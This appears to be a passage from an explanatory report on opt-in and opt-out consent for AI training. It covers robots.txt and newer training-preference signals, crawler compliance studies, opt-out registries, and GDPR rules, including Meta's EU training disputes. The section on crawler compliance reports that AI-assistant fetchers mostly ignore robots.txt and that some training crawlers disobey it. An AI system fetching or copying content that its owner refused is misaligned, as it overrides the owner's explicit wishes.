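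The law could also give creators a right to payment that they keep after signing away their other rights. Belgium gave authors and performers such a right against streaming and sharing platforms, with collecting societies claiming the money. CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) describes his opinion of 19 November in *Streamz*, a case that does not concern AI training. Szpunar thought that EU law in principle allows a right to payment separate from the right to permit the use, but that some details of the Belgian scheme break EU rules. He also thought that creators must remain free to let people use their work for nothing.

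### Copyright in the decision rule

About 5% of the Australian writers would agree under an unpaid opt-out, and 21% under an opt-in that pays what they ask. Suppose that half of the objectors try to reserve their rights and half of those use a valid form, so that a quarter succeed, while 5% of willing writers manage to license their work under opt-in. Opt-in then does better if L is above about 0.28G, which means it can do better even if wrongful exclusion is more than three times as bad as wrongful inclusion. For the MIT Press authors, of whom about 6% would accept unpaid use and half would license on conditions, the threshold is 0.67G. It falls to 0.28G if their publisher writes to them and 60% of the willing ones sign. Nobody has comparable figures for people who post holiday photographs or forum comments. If they were like the 1,000 people in the first worked case, 60% of whom would agree,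 opt-in would do better only if L were above 1.5G, and nobody could ask most of them anyway. The case for opt-in is therefore strongest for professional work with a publisher, agency or collecting society that can ask the owners. The illustrator has no such body behind her, but she is more like the writers than the holiday photographers in that she earns her living from her work.

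## Making an opt-out from web scraping reach AI developers

Suppose the illustrator decides that no AI company may train on the drawings on her website. In the EU, a valid reservation makes commercial training on them unlawful, but it doesn't remove them from datasets. She has to write an opt-out signal, crawlers have to read it, developers have to drop the pages it covers, and someone has to deal with the copies that clients and fans have posted elsewhere. If any of these steps fails, developers will treat her much as if she had never objected.

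### Knowing about the file and being able to edit it

Most web opt-outs sit in robots.txt, the file that holds a site's instructions to crawlers. In *Somesite I Used to Crawl* (2025), Liu, Luo and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that nearly 60% had never heard of it. More than three quarters of the artist websites they examined were on hosting services that didn't let the artist change the file. If knowing about robots.txt is unrelated to where an artist hosts her site, only about one artist in ten both knows about the file and can edit it.

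Some website hosts instead offer a setting to refuse AI crawlers. Liu and colleagues found that 17% of artists who used Squarespace had turned it on. Lawenda found that 0.19% of all Squarespace sites in five European countries had done so. Artists are evidently far more likely than Squarespace users in general to turn the setting on, but most had still left it off.

For her Instagram posts the illustrator has no file to edit, because robots.txt covers a whole website and only Meta can write Instagram's.

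### Ways to write the refusal

The oldest method is to list crawlers by name.

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

The robots.txt line "Disallow: /" asks a named crawler to stay away from the entire site. Site owners have to know every crawler's name and add new ones as companies launch them, and few keep up. Among the sites that Lawenda found opting out this way, between 20% and 42%, depending on the country, named only one company's crawlers, and 18% to 53% named CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. If a site names GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, but not CCBot, its content remains available to every developer that uses Common Crawl's archive. An Amsterdam court has held that a list of only some crawlers is not a valid reservation of rights.

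Website owners began adding these lists in large numbers after OpenAI published GPTBot's name in August 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) audited some 14,000 websites behind three AI training datasets. Within about a year, owners had fully closed to crawlers roughly 5% of the text in C4, one of those datasets, and more than 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Robots.txt restricted 26.5% of the 2,000 largest sources in the three datasets, but only 3.4% of a random sample. The closures could affect only later crawls, so developers who had already downloaded C4, a copy of the web from 2019, could go on using it.

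The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) avoids lists of names. A community group at W3C, the web standards organisation, designed it for the EU's text-and-data-mining exception. The owner puts a small file in a fixed place on the site:

```
[{ "location": "/", "tdm-reservation": 1 }]
```

The 1 means that the owner reserves the right to mine everything on the site. The owner can put the same statement in a page's code or in the headers that a web server sends with each file. Hardly any sites use the protocol, so developers have little reason to look for it. In lists of hundreds of thousands of sites, Lawenda found between 1 and 173 sites per country with a file of this kind that refused mining.

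Cloudflare, which carries the traffic of a large share of the world's websites, introduced Content Signals in September 2025. They add a line to robots.txt:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

The asterisk stands for every crawler that the file does not name elsewhere. *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals* (Tremante and Romm, 2025) defines three uses: search, training, and "ai-input", which covers a chatbot fetching a page to answer a question. The sample allows search, refuses training and gives no instruction on ai-input.

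The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has had a working group on AI preferences for nearly two years. Its proposed line looks similar:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

A website can set the rule "train-ai=n" for the whole site, which lets crawlers fetch its pages but refuses their use for training. The IETF group sorts these preferences by purpose because search engines use AI throughout their systems, so a general refusal of "AI" would be hard to apply. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025) describes how a server can also send "train-ai=n" with each file, which suits drawings better than a site-wide rule.

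Under their rules, an owner who means to refuse training can fail to do so in two ways. A crawler that finds a group with its own name follows that group and ignores the one with the asterisk. If the illustrator refuses training under the asterisk and writes a separate group for ExampleBot that contains only "Allow: /", she has expressed no preference to ExampleBot. Usage preferences also apply only to pages that crawlers may fetch. An owner who disallows everything has therefore not refused training, and a developer who gets one of her pages by another route receives no refusal with it.

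A companion document, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025), covers cases where several people state preferences about the same work. If any of them refuses a use, the developer should treat it as refused unless a contract allows it. If nobody has stated a preference, the result is "unknown", and Keller and Thomson take no position on what a developer should do then. Under EU law a company may train on the work in that case, but under British law it may not.

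Keller and Thomson also state that preferences create no rights of their own. A recipient may disregard a preference for reasons such as free expression, research or accessibility, for example to make captions for deaf users. The vocabulary gives people a common way to opt out, but each country's law determines the consequences.

### The signal of 30 October 2026

The owner's remaining problem is that each AI company reads different instructions. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each promised to honour one shared refusal of training. Anthropic had begun work on it too, as one of its engineers told IETF participants by email that day, according to Kessler (2026), in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*. The sample in the proposal looks like this:

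```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The sample disallows training on everything except the press kit. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, who wrote the proposal, uses the first line, where a crawler's name normally goes, to state a purpose instead. Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's software discards lines in robots.txt that it does not recognise. A new instruction such as "Content-Usage" would therefore need new software, but every crawler can already read a name followed by "Disallow".

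Elsewhere in robots.txt, "Disallow" is a request that a crawler stay away, but under this name it is a request that the company not train on pages its crawler may still fetch. Eight days earlier, Google's Gary Illyes had explained in a video that robots.txt covers crawling and not what happens to the content afterwards (Southern (2026), *Google's Illyes*). The new name also has to appear explicitly, so an owner who has blocked all crawlers with an asterisk has not refused training under this scheme.

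Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* is an individual draft, which anyone may submit, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Cooper notes that people submit more than 1,000 such drafts a year, and that the working group has adopted two others, one for the vocabulary and one for the Content-Usage line. She adds that formal status may not matter much if the four companies read the signal and enough site owners write it.

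None of the four promises has a penalty attached, and the start dates differ.

| Company | Start | What the owner still has to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Early 2027 | Refusing training also stops Google from using the site to support answers in its Gemini apps, unless the owner sets a separate rule called Google-Extended |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Use in AI answers has its own setting, page by page |
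| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | The existing rules for OpenAI's crawlers still apply alongside the signal |
| Anthropic | Rollout under way by late November 2026 | No completion date announced |

Most of these details come from Phillips (2026), *One Signal, Three Decisions*. Those about OpenAI come from its own *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*.

Microsoft will also stop treating two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Website owners who rely on these tags and do nothing before that date will be treated as permitting the AI uses they had refused.

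The shared signal covers only training, which Kelley's draft defines as using a work to change the learned parameters of a generative model. There is no equivalent signal for search or for chatbots that read a page while answering. Cooper finds the omission notable because two of the four companies account for almost all web search and could have given owners a simple way to allow search but refuse training. Google has a separate control that takes a site out of its AI search answers, but PPC Land reports that it does not affect training. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Microsoft lets owners refuse training, answers or both while staying in Bing's ordinary results.

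The omission may be tolerable for an illustrator, since few people use a chatbot instead of looking at a drawing. A news publisher may care more about chatbots summarising its articles than about developers training on them, and the new signal won't help with the summaries.

### Opt-outs that nobody chose

Site owners often did not write the opt-out signals on their sites, whichever type of signal they use. In October 2026 Lawenda crawled every site that Common Crawl had recorded between July and September in the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains, plus a larger set for Poland, and 3,445,751 sites responded. He collected each site's robots.txt, home page and any other file that could contain an opt-out. He then compared the files with platforms' templates and with one another, since identical files on many sites usually have a common source.

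Altogether 45,837 sites, or 1.3%, refused AI training. The share ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic, although all five countries apply the same EU directive. Most of the gap came from one shop platform, Shoptet, whose template produced 78% of Czech opt-outs. Without those opt-outs, the Czech rate would have been 0.84%.

| Setting | Share of the vendor's sites that refuse |
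|---|---|
| IdoSell, refusal on unless changed | 95.2% of Polish shops |
| Shoptet, refusal on unless changed | 60.3% to 67.0% in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt, off unless chosen | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace, off unless chosen | 0.19% |

The table comes close to showing that defaults affect AI opt-outs on real websites, but the platforms also attract different customers, and Lawenda does not claim that the settings alone cause the gap. His best evidence for the settings' effect comes from 25 Shoptet shops he looked up in Common Crawl's archive. The refusal had appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which is hard to explain without a platform update.

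Common Crawl's lists leave out most sites that block its crawler, so they undercount refusals. Lawenda measured this with 10,000 domains drawn at random from Slovakia's public register, of which 7,787 responded. Of those, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, so the list missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs. The other four countries do not publish their registers, but their true opt-out rates are probably also higher than their lists show. Platforms' share of opt-outs is probably lower than the lists suggest, since it was 71% on the Slovak list but 30% in the random sample.

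Popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as others. Among the 131 German sites in the world's 10,000 most visited, 31.3% opted out. This may be because popular sites have more money and lawyers, or because AI companies want their content more.

Lawenda's study has several limits. It could not detect sites that block crawlers at the network level, because such a block leaves nothing in the files. Lawenda formed his hypotheses after a first look at the data. He checked his classification against a language model's labels, although the two agreed on 299 of 300 sites. He did not ask site owners what they wanted or test whether any crawler obeyed.

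### Whether a platform's refusal is the owner's choice

The directive protects owners who have "expressly reserved" their rights, and a shopkeeper who has never opened the settings page has not done that. She may not own the copyright either, since many shops use the manufacturer's photographs. On this view, a developer could ignore Shoptet's line, and most of the recorded opt-outs in the Czech Republic would have no effect.

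However, copyright owners can act through others, as the Hamburg appeal court accepted in Kneschke's case. Shoptet has a weaker claim to act for its shopkeepers than Kneschke's stock agency had to act for him, but a shopkeeper who uses the platform lets it write the file for her, and she can change the setting.

Many critics of AI developers think the practical argument for honouring presets is stronger than the legal one. A shopkeeper who read the setting and agreed with it has the same file as one who never looked, so a developer that ignored presets would also override people who had deliberately kept them. It would risk wrongly including their content, which is harder to reverse than wrongly leaving it out.

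Accepting a preset refusal raises the question of whether a preset permission is also acceptable. A host could write "ai-train=yes" for every customer and sell access to their content. If consent is a right, the two presets differ, because a refusal leaves the owner's right intact and a permission gives it away. If consent is only a way of estimating what people want, both presets are equally poor evidence.

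Some presets are also worse for site owners than others. Shoptet's opts shops out of AI training but allows search, so a shop loses little. IdoSell's blocks AI robots more generally, so a merchant who wants chatbots to recommend her products has to find the setting and change it. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has avoided this problem by asking owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers.

### Whether crawlers obey

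Robots.txt is a request that crawlers can ignore. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested compliance by changing the robots.txt rules on their institution's websites and tracking 130 self-identified bots in the visitor logs for 40 days. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, which is a problem for anyone opting out because a complete refusal is the strictest rule. Some kinds of bots, including AI search crawlers, rarely fetched robots.txt at all.

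Liu and colleagues found better compliance among training crawlers. Most crawlers that collect training data for large companies obeyed robots.txt, with Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, the main exception. Most crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants did not obey it. The two studies are compatible, because both found that bots fetching pages to answer a question complied least. A company may regard such a visit as something its user asked for, like opening a page in a browser, but for the publisher it is still copying that she refused to allow.

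*Do generative AI assistants respect robots.txt?* (Lopez-Fonseca, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) studies the same stage and traces page visits that do not appear in the assistant's answer. An assistant can read a page without citing it, so checking compliance by looking at a chatbot's cited sources can miss some visits.

Both 2025 studies cover only crawlers that can be identified. A scraper that disguises itself as an ordinary browser would not appear among the 130 named bots, and it probably follows robots.txt less often than they do. The compliance rates of named crawlers are therefore probably an upper limit on how well robots.txt works.

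### Between the crawl and the training run

Even if a crawler obeys a website's opt-out, an AI developer may still use the site's content. Participants in a workshop on AI opt-outs, in a report published by the RFC Editor, pointed out that someone other than the AI company often runs the crawler, and that one crawl can supply data for several products.

Google's search crawler collects pages for its search index, so a site owner who blocks it disappears from Google Search. To opt out of AI training and stay in search, the owner can instead name Google-Extended in robots.txt. Google-Extended is an instruction to Google about pages the search crawler has already collected, not a separate crawler. Google told a meeting of the World Intellectual Property Organization that robots.txt is simple and scalable, and that anyone can check which pages a crawler may access. Anyone can check the Google-Extended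 instruction in the same way, but only Google can see whether it removed the pages from its training data.

The October signal extends this arrangement to three other companies. An owner who blocks GPTBot by name can check her server logs to see whether it came back. The new signal is simpler to write, but her logs can't show whether a company obeyed it, because the company may fetch the page for search and still keep it out of training.

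An opt-out can also come too late. Under Illyes and Thomson's draft, the robots.txt file in force when a crawler fetches a page applies to that copy, even if the file later changes. If a crawler copied the illustrator's portfolio in February and she refuses training in March, her refusal takes effect only after the crawler has fetched both the new file and the portfolio again. A crawler may not return for months to a small site that rarely changes, and Common Crawl keeps its old collections. A careful developer could recheck each site's current file before every training run, which would take few resources compared with the training itself.

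### Copies on other people's websites

Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who left the AI company Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, argues that opt-outs like robots.txt can't give creators control and that developers should ask first. A robots.txt file applies only to the site that hosts it, while copyright covers a work wherever it appears. If an illustrator blocks scrapers on her own site, her opt-out doesn't cover copies of her drawing on a client's blog, a fan's pinboard or a shop's page selling a mug printed with it, and she can't edit those sites' robots.txt files. Musicians have the same problem when their songs play in other people's videos.

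OpenAI acknowledged in a position paper that robots.txt is an incomplete solution because many creators don't control the sites where their work appears. In May 2024 it announced Media Manager, a tool that would identify copyrighted text, images, audio and video so that creators could opt out individual works instead of whole websites. Seven months later OpenAI had not released it, and a former employee doubted that it had ever been a priority (*OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025)).

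Unauthorized copies are a problem under opt-in too. A developer that licenses a collection of images may receive drawings that someone uploaded without the illustrator's knowledge. But opt-in puts the risk on the developer, which must answer for copying without permission. Under opt-out, the illustrator has to find every copy and persuade each host to object for her.

Supporters of opt-out have proposed several ways to attach the refusal to the work. The simplest is to write it into the image file, so that each copy includes it. Illyes and Thomson expect this to be effective but point out that each file type needs its own method, and that plain text has no standard place for a refusal. Many websites also strip this metadata when a user uploads a picture, and a screenshot never contains it.

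A registry keeps refusals in a database that developers can consult. The start-up Spawning built one in 2022 around LAION's dataset, and Stability AI agreed to respect it when training the third version of Stable Diffusion. By March 2023 it listed about 80 million images. Most came through partner platforms such as ArtStation and only a small part from individual artists, so registries, too, rely mostly on delegated consent. A registry that lists web addresses also has Newton-Rex's problem, because it misses copies at other addresses.

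Content fingerprints deal with that weakness. Software reduces each picture to a short code designed to stay nearly the same when the picture is resized or compressed. The illustrator registers the codes of her drawings, and the developer computes a code for every picture it has collected and drops close matches. YouTube's Content ID already finds copied music and video this way. Comparing short codes takes very little computing, so checking billions of pictures against a registry is affordable.

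Fingerprints still miss some copies. An angled photograph of a mug printed with a drawing may not match the original, and neither will a fan's redrawing. Loosening the match catches more copies but also wrongly excludes pictures by other people. Somebody has to check that the person who registers a drawing owns it, or a competitor could remove the artist's work from every dataset or demand payment for it. A registry helps only if developers consult it, which no law clearly obliges them to do. Registering fingerprints is a sound approach for exact copies of finished images and recordings but a weak one for text, since anyone may quote a novel.

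Website owners can also block AI crawlers instead of relying on requests. A company such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic between a website and its visitors, can refuse to deliver pages to them. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of blocking and found that it protected sites better than robots.txt did, though it had limits. It works only on crawlers that the blocker recognises. It is of little use against a search engine that also trains AI, because few illustrators can give up appearing in search results. It also does not cover copies elsewhere, and if the owner has not refused in writing, a developer that obtains such a copy has no reservation of rights to read. Owners who block crawlers should therefore also put their refusal in writing.

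### Testing an opt-out

An owner cannot find out whether a model trained on her work just by asking it. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted made-up passages in a small language model's training data and then tried to detect them. They could not detect medium-length passages repeated 100 times. They could detect longer passages repeated more often, but the test was still far from reliable. A drawing that appears once will be harder to find, so most of the useful checks concern the steps before training.

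1. Open robots.txt from a computer outside the company, and do it separately for the main site, the shop and the blog. A platform may have overwritten the owner's version or added a line of its own.
2. Look for a group that names a crawler and omits the refusal, because that crawler will ignore the refusal under the asterisk.
3. List the companies that matter and the signal that each one reads today. The shared training signal needs its own group, and until every company supports it the older rules by name have to stay.
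4. Check that the list includes CCBot if the aim is to keep out of Common Crawl, then search Common Crawl's public index for pages it already holds.
5. Put a test page behind a "Disallow" rule, link to it from the home page and watch the server's logs for a few weeks. Compare each visitor's network address with the ones that companies publish, since anyone can borrow a crawler's name.
6. Ask several chatbots about a fact that appears only on a closed page. A correct answer shows that something fetched or copied the page. A wrong answer shows very little.
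7. Run a reverse image search on a few well-known works and count the copies on other sites. If there are many, the website's file protects only a small part of what developers can find.
8. Save a dated copy of every file and setting. An owner who goes to court will have to show what the reservation looked like on the day a developer made its copy.
9. Repeat the test after each change of platform, and in March 2027 for any site that relied on Microsoft's older tags.

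A regulator can run the same tests on sites it controls, one for each signal, and publish which crawlers obeyed. It should count presets separately from owners' own refusals and draw its sample from a domain register, as Lawenda recommends. Unlike a site owner, it can also require a developer to show its filtering records and search the training data for pages whose owners had refused.

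## Personal data: when the law requires consent and when an objection is enough

A refusal in robots.txt covers the illustrator's drawings as copyrighted works. Her website also contains her name, studio address and a photograph of her. She has written on Instagram about an operation on her wrist, and her chatbot has processed emails from her clients. All of this is personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the default for it in the EU.

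Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal bases to use personal data, and consent is only one of them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, confirms in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that none of the six ranks above the others. Meta, for example, started its AI training without Europeans' agreement, so they need a form to object to it. Many people wrongly believe that the GDPR always requires consent, including Cole, who writes that it "requires explicit consent to use personal data".

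Two of them matter for AI training. Consent is an opt-in rule, while legitimate interests is closer to an opt-out rule. Under legitimate interests, a company that passes a three-part test may use the data without asking, and people may then object. The other bases rarely fit. For instance, a company may process data if it needs the data to perform a contract, but a chatbot can answer the illustrator's question without the company training on it.

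### What counts as consent

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove that the person agreed, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier use of the data unlawful.

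In 2019 the CJEU applied these requirements to defaults. Planet49, a German company, ran an online lottery whose entry page had a box already ticked to allow advertising cookies. The court held that leaving the tick in place was not consent, because nobody can tell whether a person who left it had read the text beside it or even noticed the box.

An AI company that turns training on by default for Europeans therefore does not have their consent, even if they leave the setting on. It may still be acting lawfully if it relies on legitimate interests and meets the conditions for doing so. Companies must name their legal basis when they tell people how their data is used, so the illustrator can look up which one her chatbot's provider has chosen.

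### The three-part test for legitimate interests

A company has to carry out the test itself before it starts processing the data, and keep a record. Regulators may check the result later. The EDPB's opinion, which Ireland's regulator requested in September 2024, explains how they should check it for AI models.

**Is there a legitimate interest?** The interest must be lawful, clearly described, and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot to help users can qualify. The EDPB lists copyright among the laws that may affect lawfulness, so a developer that copied the illustrator's self-portrait despite a valid reservation of rights might also be unable to rely on legitimate interest to use her personal data.

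**Is the data necessary?** If a model trained without personal data would serve the purpose equally well, using personal data is not necessary. Otherwise, the company must show that no less intrusive method would work and that the amount of data is proportionate. A developer that could have removed names and email addresses before training has to explain why it did not.

To decide whether people's interests outweigh the company's, regulators look at how private the data is, how many people the training affects, and what could happen to them, such as a model revealing something they wrote. Regulators also consider whether people could reasonably expect the use, which depends on whether the data was public, whether they gave it to the company directly, what privacy settings the service offered, and whether they know the data is online. A sentence about AI in a privacy policy is not enough to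 create that expectation.

A company that would fail at this last stage can add safeguards to tip the balance, but measures the law already requires don't count. Article 21 already gives people a limited right to object. A person must object on grounds relating to her particular situation, and the company may refuse if it demonstrates compelling reasons that override her interests. The right is unconditional only for direct marketing. Offering the limited right therefore doesn't help the company pass, but an opt-out that anyone can use without giving a reason does help, especially if the company waits between collecting the data and training on it so that people have time to respond.

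For scraped data, the EDPB also suggests that developers obey robots.txt and keep a list of people who do not want their data collected from particular sites. These suggestions make legitimate interests workable as an opt-out rule, but they are not binding. The opinion leaves each case to the regulators, so two regulators could reach different conclusions about similar companies.

### Where opt-in returns

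Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits, with some exceptions, the use of data revealing a person's health, ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership or sexual orientation, along with genetic data and biometric data that identifies someone. The two exceptions that matter most for AI training are explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". Legitimate interests is not an exception. Some American states have separate consent statutes for biometrics.

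The second exception probably covers the illustrator's own public post about her wrist operation, but it does not cover a friend's comment asking how the operation went. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under the prohibition. Taken literally, this would make most large-scale web scraping unlawful in the EU. Courts and legislators have since been looking for ways to avoid that result.

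Children also receive more protection. When an online service relies on consent, a parent must give it for a child under 16, though countries may lower that age to as low as 13. A company may rely on legitimate interests for children's data, but Article 6 specifically mentions children as people whose interests may override the company's. In the 2023 case the CJEU doubted that "product improvement" could justify Meta's large-scale use of data about its users, particularly children.

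The remaining group is people who could not have expected their data to be used this way. Suppose the illustrator once described her illness in a private message to a friend. If the messaging company later wanted to train on such messages, it would probably fail the balancing test even if the text did not count as sensitive. If it failed, it would have to get her consent or leave the messages out.

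### Meta's training on European and Brazilian posts

In May 2024, Meta told European users that from 26 June it would train its AI on their public posts, relying on legitimate interests as its legal basis. It argued that models without this data would understand European languages and culture poorly. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries, saying that Meta wanted to use years of old posts for an undefined "artificial intelligence technology", had made it hard to object, and should have asked for consent. Meta paused the plan on 14 June at the Irish regulator's request.

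On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' data, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of non-compliance. Its reasons included the choice of legal basis, the poor information Meta gave users, the obstacles to objecting, and the use of children's data without adequate safeguards. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta promised to notify users, simplify the objection form and leave out the data of people under 18. Meta had to make its opt-out easier to use but did not have to switch to opt-in.

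Meta restarted its training in Britain in autumn 2024 but took longer in the EU, where the Irish regulator had asked for the opinion that the EDPB issued that December. On 14 April 2025, Meta announced that it would train in the EU from 27 May, using adults' public posts and comments and people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant, but not private messages. It sent users a notice with a link to an objection form and said it would honour every objection, including those from 2024. The Irish regulator did not oppose the start, but asked for a report on how well the safeguards worked.

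People had 43 days to respond. A consumer association in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction. The court refused on 23 May. It accepted that building AI was a legitimate interest and saw no milder method that would serve Meta equally well. In the balancing test, it gave weight to four facts: search engines could already find the posts, Meta had announced the plan, Meta would remove direct identifiers such as email addresses, and users could object or make their posts private.

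The weakest part of the ruling concerns sensitive data. Users had made their own sensitive posts public, but people also post about their friends' illnesses and their children's schools. For this material the court borrowed a rule from search engine cases, under which the prohibition applies only once the person concerned asks the company to remove the data. That turns an opt-in rule into an opt-out rule for people who may not have an account or know about the post. Unlike a search engine, which can remove a link, Meta cannot remove a post from a trained model. The court made only a preliminary assessment in an urgent application, so other courts may disagree.

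noyb had sent Meta a formal warning in May 2025, again asking for opt-in. It argued that consent from only 10% of users would be enough for Meta to learn European languages. If so, the loss from leaving out willing users would be small. Whether Meta could have reached 10% depends on how it asked. A switch in a menu would probably have produced a few per cent at most, while a prompt like the iPhone's would have passed 10% easily.

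The most recent dispute began in October 2026, when Meta changed its commercial terms for business accounts. According to Cole, the new terms let Meta use content from websites connected to those accounts to develop, improve and train its products. After protests from artists and small businesses, Meta postponed the start from 30 October to 20 November, removed the word "train" and limited the use to "advertising and business products". The revised terms still give Meta considerable freedom to use the content in developing those products.

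Users in the EU and the UK could object through Meta's existing form, which lists use by Meta AI and use by third parties as separate options. Meta emailed some of them to say it had approved their objections. Users in the United States had no such way to object.

Even in the EU, the form covers only personal information, and Cole notes that the GDPR does not protect data about companies unless it identifies a person. An illustrator trading under her own name can therefore object to the use of more data than a company selling the same prints can. For her drawings, she would use a separate refusal, a reservation of rights, which stops copying that relies on the text-and-data-mining exception. But a business owner who accepts terms that license her website's content may have given Meta permission that makes the exception irrelevant. She should read the terms before relying on either the objection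 or the reservation.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding rules on AI training to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests when developing and operating AI, and people would have an unconditional right to object. As of December 2026 this is still only a proposal, though another part of the package, which delayed deadlines in the AI Act, has been in force since July.

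Supporters of the article want legal certainty more than a new permission. Companies already rely on legitimate interests, but noyb and others dispute that this is lawful, and a European developer cannot easily plan a model around a legal basis that a court might reject. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the article as a gain because it would remove this uncertainty.

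In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, replied in a joint opinion that the article was unnecessary because the EDPB had already accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis in some cases in Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, *Digital Omnibus*). If legislators kept the article, the regulators wanted it to refer explicitly to the three-part test (PPC Land, *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections*). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, accepts legitimate interests where a company applies the test properly, but opposes a special provision that ties the basis to large-scale AI development.

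National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, removed Article 88c in their April draft, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. The Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) records Denmark's complaint in June that little simplification remained without the article. By September the Irish government, which was chairing the talks, had brought the idea back as Article 88bis. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), by the European teachers' union federation ETUCE, urged governments to reject it because it would cover pupils' and teachers' data.

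The governments agreed their position on 21 October, as announced in Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains what it contains:

- Companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The balancing test remains, because it is part of that legal basis.
- Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis.
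- Sensitive data may remain in training sets if it got there incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

In *AI* (2026), noyb reads Article 88bis as making almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, a result its founder, Max Schrems, calls "nothing but a digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb thinks the references to safeguards add nothing because those safeguards are required anyway.

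Cornelißen's reading is closer to the structure of the law. A company that relies on Article 6(1)(f) has to pass the balancing test, and a provision that refers to this basis does not obviously remove that requirement. The reference to Article 21 also seems to add a little, since the right to object currently covers legitimate interests and public tasks but not, say, processing under a contract. But noyb has a good point about the practical effect. If the GDPR named AI as a proper use of legitimate interests, a regulator would find it harder to conclude that a particular developer had failed the test. The governments also replaced the Commission's unconditional right to object with the ordinary one, which lets a company refuse.

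Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The votes don't reliably show what governments think about AI training. Cornelißen reports that Germany's main complaint was weak protection for trade secrets, and noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI article. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia were among the governments that objected to the article itself, because they thought the GDPR should not single out one technology. Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify any use of real people's data, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

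The European Parliament has not settled its position. Its draft report of June 2026 largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The two members in charge disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, told a consumer conference that she would accept no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Ströbele Romero reports that they were working through more than 1,500 amendments in October. Parliament expects to decide in February 2027 and can begin negotiating with the governments only after that.

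A product team planning a European launch in early 2027 should therefore work from the current GDPR and Opinion 28/2024. If it offers an unconditional opt-out before training starts and keeps sensitive data out as far as it can, it will probably satisfy whatever Parliament and the governments agree.

### Britain after its 2025 data act

The UK kept the GDPR's two routes when it left the EU. In late 2024 its regulator concluded that legitimate interests was the only legal basis available for training generative AI on scraped data, because developers have no way to ask the people concerned for consent. Meta relied on the same basis for its British launch.

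The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests that need no balancing test, such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people. AI training is not on the list, so a developer still has to pass all three parts of the legitimate interests test. The Act also defines scientific research to include commercial work. Some developers may argue that training a model is research, which would make it easier to reuse data collected for another purpose, but the definition covers only research that can reasonably be described as scientific.

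British policy could still change through guidance. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) reports that a new Information Commission has replaced the Information Commissioner's Office, and that businesses are waiting for the regulator's code of practice on AI.

### Opt-out, opt-in and browser signals in the United States

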